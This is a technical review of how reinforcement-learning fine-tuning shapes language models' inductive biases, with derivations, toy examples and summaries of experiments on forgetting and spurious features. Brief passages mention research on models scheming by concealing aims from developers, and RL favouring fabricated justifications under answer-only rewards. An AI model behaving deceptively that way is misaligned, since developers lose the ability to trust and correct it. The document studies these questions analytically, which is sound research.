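# How reinforcement-learning fine-tuning changes the inductive biases of language models, and how such shifts are measured

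## What inductive bias means for a fine-tuned language model

A language model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it, training it for a shorter time towards particular behaviour. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one of the main ways to do this. The model writes answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the model's weights are updated to make high-scoring answers more likely. The rule can only score answers that come up during training, so the model's behaviour on other inputs also depends on its inductive bias.

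Take an invented case. A shop trains a model to read customers' letters and answer "refund" or "no refund", with a reward of 1 for each decision that agrees with the shop's records and 0 otherwise. In the training letters, every customer who encloses a receipt happens to write politely, and every customer without one is rude. Two rules then earn full reward: refund people with receipts, or refund polite people. After training, a rude letter arrives with a receipt in it. The rules now disagree, and no reward from training bears on which of them the model should follow. It will answer something all the same. If the shop trained twenty such models and eighteen of them refused the rude customer, the reward could not explain that regularity, since it was equally compatible with the opposite. Inductive bias is the name for what does: a learner's preference among solutions that fit its training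 signal equally well. ("Preference" means a tendency here and implies nothing about wanting.)

Every learner that extrapolates has an inductive bias, meaning the functions it tends to learn from limited data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) derive this from the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm does better than another on average if any function could have produced the data. An algorithm that does well on some problems must therefore favour some functions over others.

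### Three senses of the term

With a language model, the "learner" could be the training method or the model itself, because a finished model can also learn from new examples. As a result, the term "inductive bias" is used for three different quantities.

The bias of the procedure is a training method's tendency to reach one solution rather than others that earn the same reward, from a given starting model. The starting model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study. To measure this bias, the shop would repeat its training many times from the same starting model, count how often the trained model follows the receipt rule, and then do the same with another training method on the same letters.

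A trained model's bias as a learner is its tendency to infer one rule over another from ambiguous examples in its prompt or in further training. Suppose the shop gives its finished refund model a new job, sorting parcels, with examples in which every parcel that has a customs form also has a friendly note. This bias affects whether the model learns to sort by the form or by the note.

A trained model's out-of-distribution preference is what it tends to do on inputs where its training reward did not distinguish between behaviours. Measuring this preference requires no further training. The shop gives the model the rude letter with the receipt and reads its answer.

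Inferring one of these from another is often a mistake. Suppose the refund model refuses the rude customer. The starting model may already have linked politeness with saying yes, in which case almost any training method would have kept the link, and the refusal is not evidence of a bias specific to RL. A single training run may also have arrived at the politeness rule by chance. And a habit the model shows with refunds may not carry over to requests about parcels.

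There is some evidence that a model can perform very well on its training task without having the inductive bias one would expect from it. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted trajectories well even for solar systems it had not seen. They then fine-tuned it on a small dataset in which the correct output was the gravitational force on the planet. A model with a bias towards Newtonian mechanics should have predicted the remaining forces correctly, but this one predicted them badly, and the law that best described its predictions was nonsensical and changed from one slice of data to another. Their general test, which they call an inductive bias probe, adapts a model to many small synthetic datasets that are all consistent with a postulated set of underlying states. It then measures how often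 the model gives the same output to two inputs in the same state, and how often it gives different outputs to inputs in different states. Both measures are needed because a model that always gave the same output would score perfectly on the first. The networks in the physics experiment were purpose-built and trained without RL, so the result does not show what RL does.

Reizinger et al. argue more generally in *Position* that two language models can assign practically the same probabilities to text, and so have equivalent test loss, yet behave very differently. Their case studies include how a model extends a rule to unseen inputs, learns from examples in a prompt, and responds to fine-tuning. In the terms used above, test loss determines neither a model's out-of-distribution preference nor its bias as a learner.

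A test of a model's inductive biases can give different results depending on whether the model learns by further training or from examples in the prompt. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these two modes on artificial languages by correlating their losses on the same test strings. The biases were often similar but not equal, and they became less similar as the number of examples grew. The measure is rather indirect, since the same strings may be hard for two learners that follow different rules, but the results are reason enough not to substitute a prompt test for a training test.

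### How fine-tuning changes a model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given example outputs. For a prompt $x$ and an example answer $y$ made up of tokens (words or pieces of words) $y_1, y_2, \dots$, it minimizes

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that this is the same loss as in the original training on text, except that the prompt's own tokens do not count.

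In RL there is no example answer to copy. The model samples its own, the reward scores it, and the weights move along the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the thing that chooses the outputs, here the model):

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big].$$

$J$ is the expected reward, and $A_t$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the sampled output did than the model's average from that point. A positive advantage makes the sampled tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Setting every $A_t$ to 1 and taking $y$ from a file of examples gives the SFT update, so the two methods differ in where the text comes from and how much each piece of it counts. RL in this form is on-policy, meaning that it trains on outputs sampled from the model's current distribution. In the refund case,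 a correct "refund" receives the same advantage whether the model relied on a receipt or a polite tone, because no term in the formula represents the rule the model used.

Two algorithms, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), recur in the experiments, and they differ mainly in how they estimate the advantage. PPO trains an additional network to predict the reward still to come at each token, so the advantage can vary within an answer. GRPO instead samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the answer. Both algorithms stop reinforcing a change in a token's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a set limit. As Lambert discusses, dividing by the standard deviation gives extra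 weight to prompts on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong. In a group of eight, a correct answer has an advantage of 1 if four answers are correct, but about 2.6 if it is the only correct one. Standard GRPO also averages the loss within each answer, which gives a token in a short answer more influence on the update than a token in a long one. A comparison between RL and another method therefore always tests one particular version of RL.

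Many recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the starting model and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure (not a symmetric one) of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A larger $\beta$ holds the model closer to where it began. Lambert reports that many developers who train models for reasoning now switch the penalty off entirely. This matters for the interpretation of experiments, because a finding that RL stays close to the starting model means less if the objective contained an explicit instruction to do so.

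There are two main kinds of reward. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model so that the probability of preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ equals $\sigma(r_a - r_b)$, where $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards the model assigns and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. In RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program such as an answer checker or a test suite scores the output, typically 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. A reward model is learned from comparisons that can fit more than one rule. If people usually prefer the more thorough answer and the thorough answer is usually longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. An answer checker isn't learned from comparisons, but it scores only the final result, so every method of reaching that result earns the same reward.

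### Ambiguous training and the conflict test

Most experiments on the question have the structure of the refund story. The researcher trains a model on data where two rules agree, then runs a conflict test on inputs where the rules give different answers. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues set the template for this design in language-model research with *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020). They took the idea of ambiguous training from a 2006 paper by Colin Wilson on how people learn sound patterns. They tested whether RoBERTa, an early language model that developers fine-tuned into text classifiers, tends to learn rules about grammar rather than rules about the surface of a sentence.

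In one task, the positive sentences are those whose main verb is in the "-ing" form. In the training data, "the" also comes before "a" in all the positive sentences and in none of the others, so a classifier can get every label right by using either the verb or the word order. The test sentences reverse the word order, so a classifier that relies on it gets every label wrong. The full set of 20 tasks pairs each of four grammatical features with each of five surface features in this way. The test sentences are built from different templates than the training sentences, so that a classifier cannot succeed by recognizing a familiar pattern.

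They ran control tasks beforehand, with one feature at a time and no ambiguity. A model that cannot detect the form of a verb will of course follow word order, but that tells us about its abilities and not its preferences. Where a model failed the control for a feature, the authors excluded its results on that feature. (Passing the control still leaves open that one feature is much easier to read off the model's internal representations than the other, a property known as extractability.)

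The result of the conflict test is a linguistic bias score. It is the Matthews correlation between the classifier's answers and the labels that the grammatical rule would give:

$$\frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count the correct positive and negative answers and $FP$ and $FN$ the incorrect ones. If both labels and both answers occur equally often, this comes to twice the accuracy minus one. A score of 1 means that the classifier follows grammar throughout, and −1 that it follows the surface rule throughout.

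A score of 0 means that the classifier shows neither bias. It can score 0 by guessing at random, by following the grammatical rule on half the sentences and the surface rule on the other half, or by using some third rule. An average of 0 can also hide strong biases in individual runs, since ten runs at 1 and ten at −1 average to 0. Warstadt and colleagues therefore plotted the full spread of scores. They also tested on new sentences where the two rules still agreed, which helps to separate a classifier that follows each rule some of the time from one that carried neither over to the new templates.

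The score also gives two models the same −1 even if one of them would have needed very little evidence to switch to the other rule. To measure the strength of a bias, Warstadt and colleagues used a method they call inoculation, which they credit to earlier work by Liu and colleagues. They replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training data with sentences on which only the grammatical rule gave the right label. The less inoculation a model needs before it switches, the weaker its bias toward the surface rule. Versions of RoBERTa pretrained on a billion words switched between 0.1% and 0.3%, those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on one million words never completed the switch. The public version, pretrained on roughly 30 billion words, sometimes used the grammatical rule with no inoculation at all. Most of the models could already detect the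 grammatical features in the control tasks, so the additional text mainly changed which features they used. The preference also depended heavily on the pair of rules. Most models readily ignored sentence length, while a rule based on capital letters was hard to displace.

These were small classifiers and the fine-tuning was supervised, so the figures have no bearing on what RL does to a current model. The design can still be used for RL, but what it measures depends on what the experimenter varies. Warstadt and colleagues kept the fine-tuning method fixed and varied the model, which measures the bias of the model as a learner. Keeping the starting model fixed and comparing SFT with RL measures the bias of the procedure. A conflict test on a finished model, with no ambiguous training beforehand, measures its out-of-distribution preference, provided that the original reward did not settle the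 conflict. That condition is hard to check for models on the market because their training data are seldom public.

### The dispute over the word

In machine learning, "inductive bias" has mostly referred to low-level properties of networks and training methods. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), for instance, gives the "simplicity bias" of neural networks as its example of a general bias, and proposes changing biases through architectures, optimizers and the choice of initial weights. Under this usage, a model's readiness to deceive its users would not count as an inductive bias.

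The disagreement came up in the discussion of *Understanding and Controlling LLM Generalization*, a research agenda posted on an online forum. The agenda is about which of several policies with similar loss a language model tends to learn by default, and it focuses mainly on traits such as scheming, where a model conceals aims that its developers would reject. A reader objected that inductive bias belongs to a much lower level of abstraction than scheming, and wondered whether the term was only a metaphor. The agenda's author agreed about the level and gave it as the reason for preferring "generalization propensities", but added that any account of these high-level tendencies would have to be consistent with theories of generalization in simpler settings.

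From here on, "inductive bias" covers both levels, because the definition drawn from the refund letters is not limited to one. When honest and deceptive behavior earn the same reward, the choice between them has the same form as the choice between receipts and politeness, and the same kind of experiment can measure it. The objection does hold for explanation, since a network's bias toward simple functions is no basis for inferring whether it will be honest.

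Some work on reward models uses "inductive bias" more loosely than this report does. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) applies the term to cues in the preference data, such as answer length, flattery and formatting. Those cues are spurious features, which merely correlate with the reward in training. The inductive bias is the learner's tendency to rely on them when better features are available.

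## Theory: which policy reinforcement learning picks among equally rewarded ones

When several answers to a prompt earn the same reward, how often the trained model gives each one depends on the starting model, any penalty in the objective, and the update rule. We can calculate these frequencies exactly in the simplest setting, where a policy is a list of probabilities over a finite set of answers.

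In a simple example, a prompt has four possible answers. The starting model gives A with probability 0.60, B with 0.30, C with 0.08 and D with 0.02. A is wrong and earns a reward of 0, while B, C and D are correct and each earn 1. The starting model is therefore right 40% of the time.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Written out for this prompt, with $\pi_0$ for the starting model, the KL-penalised objective is

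$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

To find its maximum, define a new distribution by multiplying each starting probability by an exponential of the reward and normalizing:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this for $r(y)$ in the objective leaves

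$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is zero when $\pi = \pi^*$ and positive otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the only optimum. The ratio between any two answers under it is

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\; e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta},$$

and if the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the answers keep their original ratio. In the example, B remains 3.75 times as likely as C at every value of $\beta$. Accuracy rises as the penalty weakens, from 64% at $\beta = 1$ to 83% at $\beta = 0.5$ and over 99.9% at $\beta = 0.1$. In the limit the optimum is B 0.75, C 0.20 and D 0.05, which are the starting probabilities divided by 0.40.

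### The Razor theorem

Without a penalty, every policy that avoids A has the maximum expected reward of 1, including one that always gives D. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that on-policy RL nevertheless tends towards the fully rewarded policy closest to the starting model. Their argument begins with a lemma about rejection sampling, which means drawing answers from a distribution $p$ and discarding the wrong ones. Among all distributions $q$ that contain only correct answers, the one that this leaves has the smallest $D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$. The proof takes one line. If $S$ is the set of correct answers and $q$ lies entirely within it, then

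$$D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid S)) - \log p(S),$$

and only the first term depends on $q$.

In the example, rejection sampling again gives B, C and D probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The KL divergence from the original model is $-\ln 0.40 = 0.92$ nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Supervised fine-tuning on data where every answer is D would also produce a perfectly accurate model, but its KL divergence would be $-\ln 0.02 = 3.91$ nats.

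The theorem extends this from one round of sampling to a whole training run. Let the set of outputs be finite, the reward binary and the available policies a convex family $\Pi$, and let $P^*$ be the set of policies with an expected reward of 1. Under "suitable regularity conditions", policy gradient then converges to

$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

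The proof treats training as alternating between discarding the current policy's wrong answers and fitting the model to the rest. The detailed version in the appendix assumes that the policies form an exponential family (roughly, one whose log-probabilities are linear in the parameters), that every answer has positive probability under each policy, and that the family contains a perfectly rewarded policy. Strictly, the last two conditions conflict whenever a wrong answer exists, so the result is best read as describing a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the policies a neural network can represent generally do not form such a family, which may prevent exact convergence.

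### What an ordinary gradient does

The fitting step matters a good deal. Suppose the policy is a softmax, with one adjustable score (a logit) $z_y$ per answer and probabilities proportional to $e^{z_y}$. The gradient of the expected reward $J$ is then

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - J\big).$$

At the start $J = 0.40$, so the logits of B, C and D rise at rates of 0.18, 0.048 and 0.012, and that of A falls at 0.24. The gap between B and C widens at

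$$(0.30 - 0.08)(1 - 0.40) = 0.132$$

per unit of step size. B and C earn the same reward, but B comes up more often in the samples and collects more reinforcement. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same relation for GRPO: the expected change in the log-ratio of two correct answers is proportional to their shared advantage times the difference between their probabilities.

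A natural gradient measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution instead of the change in the logits, which here cancels the factor $\pi(y)$. All three correct logits rise at the same rate, 0.60, so the ratios between their probabilities don't change. With small steps, the policy passes through the KL-penalised optima for ever smaller $\beta$ and ends with probabilities of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05.

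We can also calculate where the path ends for the ordinary gradient. Under small steps, the difference $e^{-z_B} - e^{-z_C}$ and the sum of all the logits both stay constant, and together they determine the policy at any given accuracy.

| Policy | A (wrong) | B | C | D | KL from start, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| KL projection (natural gradient, in the limit) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.92 |
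| Ordinary gradient at 99% accuracy | 0.010 | 0.955 | 0.029 | 0.006 | 1.03 |
| Ordinary gradient, in the limit | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.20 |
| SFT on D alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 |

So the ordinary gradient does not reach the theorem's policy even in this simple setting, because the proof assumes a complete fit to the filtered answers in every round. An ordinary gradient step moves only part of the way to that fit and favours B, so the next round of filtering starts from a policy already tilted towards B. The example also contradicts the appendix's claim that inexact fits lead to the same limit if their errors add up to a finite amount. One ordinary step of size 1 raises the ratio of B to C from 3.75 to about 4.28, and any number of exact rounds afterwards would preserve that ratio.

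A weaker form of the Razor claim still holds. A policy that always gives B is only 0.29 nats further from the starting model than the true minimum, and far closer than one that always gives D. A model can stop giving C and D entirely while adding little KL divergence, because the starting model seldom gave them. A model with low KL divergence can therefore still have lost much of the variety among its correct answers.

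Finite samples make the loss worse. At the start, D appears in only 15% of groups of eight sampled answers, and it gets no reinforcement when it is missing. Lochab and colleagues ran GRPO on a toy softmax policy with three correct outputs, and the probability concentrated on the output that was most likely at the start. When they started from equal probabilities, the policy still collapsed onto whichever correct output had been sampled more often by chance. Because the final output is random in that second case, only repeated runs can distinguish this collapse from a real preference for common answers.

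### The squeezing effect

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove what looks like the opposite of the Razor theorem. They model reasoning as a walk through layers of states, from a question to an answer. A path is hard if at least one of its steps is rare under the starting model. Their theorem covers PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE (the basic policy-gradient method), all without a KL penalty and with exact gradients. With enough training, the probability of every valid hard path falls below any chosen threshold, and the model fails on questions that only a hard path can solve. They call this squeezing. If the theorem is right, the combined probability of C and D should approach zero, whereas under the Razor theorem it would be a quarter.

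Both results can hold because their assumptions differ in two ways. First, Bu and colleagues analyse the ordinary softmax gradient, which favours common steps, while the other result assumes a complete fit in every round. Second, they assume that a valid path solves a share of the questions proportional to its probability in the starting model, so common paths earn more reward on average. In their proof, the difference between the updates for a hard and an easy step has one term for the resulting gap in advantage and another for the gap in probability. Only the probability term is an inductive bias, since the advantage term comes from RL following the reward. The theorem does not determine how much of the squeezing each term causes.

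Bu and colleagues simulated the effect, with and without a KL penalty, using four layers of two states each. On the training task, the starting model produced 21.7% valid easy paths and 8.1% valid hard ones, a ratio of about 2.7. REINFORCE changed these shares to 94.3% and 3.4%, a ratio of 27. A version of GRPO with a KL penalty gave 46.5% and 16.3%, which kept the ratio close to its starting value, at 2.9, but left 37% of paths invalid, against 2% for REINFORCE. Bu and colleagues explicitly decline to claim that their results carry over to large models, and the simulation is far too small to show that they do. Its results do agree with the formula for the KL-penalised optimum, which predicts both the preserved ratio and the lower accuracy.

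### Finding paths in a graph

The theory so far takes the set of answers as given. In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ask how the training data limit what a model can learn. They reduce planning to finding a path through a graph, where the model is given a start node and a target node and must write out a valid route one node at a time. They assume that the model's choice of the next node depends only on the target and the current node.

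Under that assumption they derive exactly what SFT learns. If the training paths contain the combination of target $i$, current node $j$ and next node $k$ a total of $N_{i,j,k}$ times, the optimal probability of moving to $k$ is

$$\frac{N_{i,j,k}}{\sum_{k'} N_{i,j,k'}}.$$

A model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) reproduces how often nodes occurred together in the training paths, whether or not those frequencies reflect the graph. Even when two moves are equally valid, the model assigns more probability to the one that the training paths used more often. This is the spurious solution of SFT. If a pair of target and current node never occurs in training, any output distribution for that pair is optimal under the training loss, so the model's behavior there depends entirely on its inductive bias.

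Wang and colleagues analyze models trained to find paths between nodes in a graph. They prove that, with a reward of 1 for a valid path and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty, the policy-gradient loss at each step is the same as the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the valid paths the model has just generated. In their analysis, RL's advantage comes from exploration, because the model generates valid paths that were not in the original training data and then trains on them. When they tested a one-layer transformer on a random graph of 100 nodes, more SFT on the same data steadily lowered accuracy on new pairs of nodes, while policy gradient raised it.

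However, the model's paths became less varied. Without a KL penalty, the model kept losing variety after it reached 100% training accuracy, until it gave a single path for each pair of nodes. Further training then reduced its accuracy on new pairs. A theorem explains the continued loss by showing that the expected divergence from a uniform choice among the valid next nodes never decreases, even when every output is correct. At that stage, a reward of 1 reinforces whichever correct path is sampled, but no path gains probability on average, so the loss must come from sampling noise. This continued loss depends on the algorithm, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and so makes no update from a group in which every answer is correct. Wang and colleagues find that training with a KL penalty has a stable point of the same form as the optimum above. In their experiment, the penalty preserved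 variety but limited training accuracy.

### Small changes in the reward

Ties between answers also make the optimal policy sensitive to the reward. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) treats text generation as a sequence of decisions and studies how the optimal policy depends on the reward function. Changing the reward by at most $\varepsilon$ changes the optimal value of each action by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma < 1$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. The optimal policy also changes smoothly if the best action in every state is unique for all rewards near the original one. But if two or more actions tie for best, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only optimal action. A policy that spread its choices evenly over $m$ tied actions then shifts by $(m-1)/m$ in total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes in probability), however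 small the bonus.

In the four-answer example, suppose the checker mistakenly awards D an extra 0.01. The optimal policy is now to give D every time, although the starting model gave it once in fifty. Xu proves that entropy regularization, a bonus for randomness, makes the map from rewards to optimal policies continuous. A KL penalty also smooths the jump, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. The extra 0.01 multiplies the odds of D against B by $e^{0.01/\beta}$. This raises D's share of the correct answers from 5% to only 5.5% at $\beta = 0.1$, but to 99.9% at $\beta = 0.001$.

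Xu uses the result to explain several known failures of RL-trained models. For example, if the reward checks only the final answer, sound reasoning and a fabricated justification earn the same reward, and any small imperfection in the reward can determine which one training favors. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem concerns optimal policies, and a real training run may stop long before it reaches one. Even with the mistaken bonus for D, the ordinary gradient initially raises B's logit about 15 times as fast as D's. In a run of moderate length, the starting model's existing behavior is likely to matter more than a tiny difference in reward.

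### Does RL stay closer in practice?

Shenfeld and colleagues tested their claim by measuring forgetting, the loss of old abilities when a model learns a new task. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. The RL runs used a binary reward and no KL penalty. They measured the language models' old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. RL improved performance on the new tasks with almost no loss on the unrelated benchmarks. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only with substantial forgetting, most sharply in mathematics.

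However, the example answers for SFT came from other models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry, so these comparisons vary the source of the text along with the training method. To separate the two, the researchers built a small task called ParityMNIST, in which a network sees a handwritten digit and may answer with any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the labels 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 all count as correct. They trained the network on this task and on pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. One SFT dataset labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd ones.

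Across the training methods, forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against the KL divergence from the starting model on the new task. A quadratic fit had an $R^2$ of 0.96, so divergence accounted for nearly all the variation. For the language models the figure was 0.71, a clear relationship with a good deal left unexplained. On ParityMNIST, the size of the weight changes and the shift in internal activations predicted forgetting much less well, with values between 0.34 and 0.58. (They attributed the sparse weight updates that others had reported for RL to low-precision number formats.)

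The paper's strongest evidence about the cause comes from a version of SFT called the oracle. The researchers calculated the fully correct label distribution closest to the starting network, drew training labels from it, and ran ordinary SFT on those labels. The oracle forgot less than RL. SFT on outputs from an RL-trained model also matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting. RL's advantage here therefore comes from the distribution it trains towards, and SFT can have the same advantage with suitable data. This also fits the four-answer calculation, where the ordinary gradient comes near the closest correct policy but overshoots it.

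Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether the divergence stays small because RL trains on the model's own outputs or because it usually lowers the probability of wrong ones. On the chemistry task, they compared four objectives, one for each combination of having or lacking these two features.

| Objective | Source of the outputs | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Low |
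| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Low |
| SimPO | Other models | Yes | High |
| SFT | Other models | No | High |

The source of the outputs mattered, while the use of wrong answers made little difference. Shenfeld and colleagues present this as evidence against the view that RL causes less forgetting because it learns from negative examples, which they ascribe to Lai, Zhao and colleagues' *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (2025). In a version of that paper dated June 2026, Lai and colleagues give a different explanation, arguing that RL concentrates its updates on examples the model can already partly solve, and that examples beyond its ability contribute little harmful change.

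The four-way comparison does not test that account, because GRPO and 1–0 Reinforce are both selective in the way Lai and colleagues describe. Neither method makes an update from a prompt when every sampled answer is wrong. The oracle result is evidence that selectivity is not necessary for low forgetting, since the oracle supplied a correct label for every training image and training on those labels still caused the least forgetting, but ParityMNIST is a very small task.

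Lai and colleagues also found less forgetting with RL than with SFT. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a model that handles images and text, on seven datasets in sequence. With SFT, final accuracy on each dataset was on average 10.4 points below its earlier peak, and the score on MMMU, a general test, fell from 52.1% to 40.1%. With RL, the MMMU score rose to 54.2%. Their main RL runs included a weak KL penalty, but they concluded from further tests that neither the penalty nor written-out reasoning was the main cause of the difference. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the learning rate was ten times higher for SFT than for RL. The sweep over settings by Shenfeld and colleagues is better evidence that tuning alone doesn't explain the gap.

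The Razor theorem and the forgetting law also use opposite directions of KL divergence: the theorem concerns minimizing $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$, while the best predictor of forgetting was $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$. The second is infinite for any policy that never gives an answer the starting model sometimes gave, even a wrong one, so a perfectly accurate policy cannot minimize it in any useful sense. The mismatch probably matters little in these experiments. On ParityMNIST, the theorem's direction predicted forgetting almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.93. In the four-answer example, the same split among the correct answers minimizes both divergences at any fixed error rate.

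### Behaviour on other prompts

A more serious gap is that the theorem and the forgetting law both measure distance only on prompts from the training task. Suppose the model in the refund example answers with a single word. The receipt rule and the politeness rule then have the same KL divergence from the starting model on the training letters, in either direction, so neither the reward nor a preference for the closest policy favors one rule over the other.

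The forgetting law connects the training prompts to other inputs only through average scores on old benchmarks. Two models can have the same divergence on the new task and the same average loss elsewhere, yet follow different rules. What happens on other prompts depends on which parts of the network those prompts share with the training task, and a theorem about one list of probabilities doesn't cover that. As a small example, the simulation by Bu and colleagues included a second task with a different question and answer but some of the same intermediate steps. The starting model produced valid paths for that task 21% of the time. After REINFORCE on the first task alone, the figure was 2.4%, and after GRPO with a KL penalty it was 56%.

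## Experiments in which two cues predict the reward

Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023) ran the most direct conflict test of RL in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*. They planted two features in the training prompts, a target feature that decides the reward and a spurious feature. They took their design and central measurement from *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, a study of supervised learning by Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021).

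### The supervised study behind it

Lovering and colleagues set out to explain a mismatch in earlier findings. A probe, a small classifier trained on a language model's internal representations, could recover who did what to whom in a sentence with more than 90% accuracy. Yet after fine-tuning, BERT, an early language model, labeled "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer". The two sentences share all their words, and 90% of the training pairs with that property were labeled as implications. BERT relied on word overlap, a cruder cue, even though its representations contained the information needed for the right answer.

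They hypothesized that two quantities predict which feature a fine-tuned model will use: how easily the model can learn to detect each feature (its extractability), and how many training examples contradict the spurious feature. They divided the inputs into four groups, which had both features, neither, only the spurious feature, or only the target feature. They started with a training set containing equal numbers of "both" and "neither" examples, on which the two features always agree, then replaced between 0.1% and 50% of it with spurious-only examples. The training set never included target-only examples.

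Lovering and colleagues built 20 pairs of features from three rules of English grammar and a few surface cues, such as sentence length and tense. For each pair, they recorded the smallest share of spurious-only examples at which the model classified almost perfectly. The easier the target was to extract relative to the spurious feature, the smaller the share the model needed. The rank correlation between relative extractability and this share was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2, which Cruz and colleagues later used. Lovering and colleagues caution that they have not shown the relationship to be causal, because they measured extractability but did not manipulate it.

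### Measuring extractability in bits

Probe accuracy is a poor measure of extractability. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) gives an example from the lowest layer of ELMo, another early language model. A probe on that layer identified parts of speech with 93.7% accuracy, but it scored 96.3% on a control task in which every word had a randomly chosen tag. The layer would seem to represent the random tags better than parts of speech if accuracy were the only measure.

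They measure instead how many bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the inputs. In the version that Lovering and colleagues adopted, the sender and the receiver agree beforehand on a type of classifier and a way of training it. The sender transmits a first small block of labels with no model at all, which costs one bit per yes-or-no label. Both sides train the classifier on that block, and the sender uses its predictions to encode the next block. A label to which the classifier gave probability $q$ costs $-\log_2 q$ bits, so confident correct predictions are nearly free. Both sides then retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until the labels run out. With $K$ possible labels and blocks that end at positions $t_1, t_2, \dots, t_S$, the total is

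$$L = t_1 \log_2 K - \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big),$$

where $\theta_i$ are the classifier's weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples.

Suppose 800 yes-or-no labels are encoded in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 400. For an easy feature, the classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.9 after the first block and 0.99 from then on. The blocks take 100, 15, 3 and 6 bits, or 124 in all. For a hard feature, the probabilities after each of the first three blocks are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and the total is about 408 bits. Both classifiers might be equally accurate after seeing all 800 examples, but the second needed far more data to get there. On ELMo's lowest layer, the parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302, even though accuracy was higher on the random tags.

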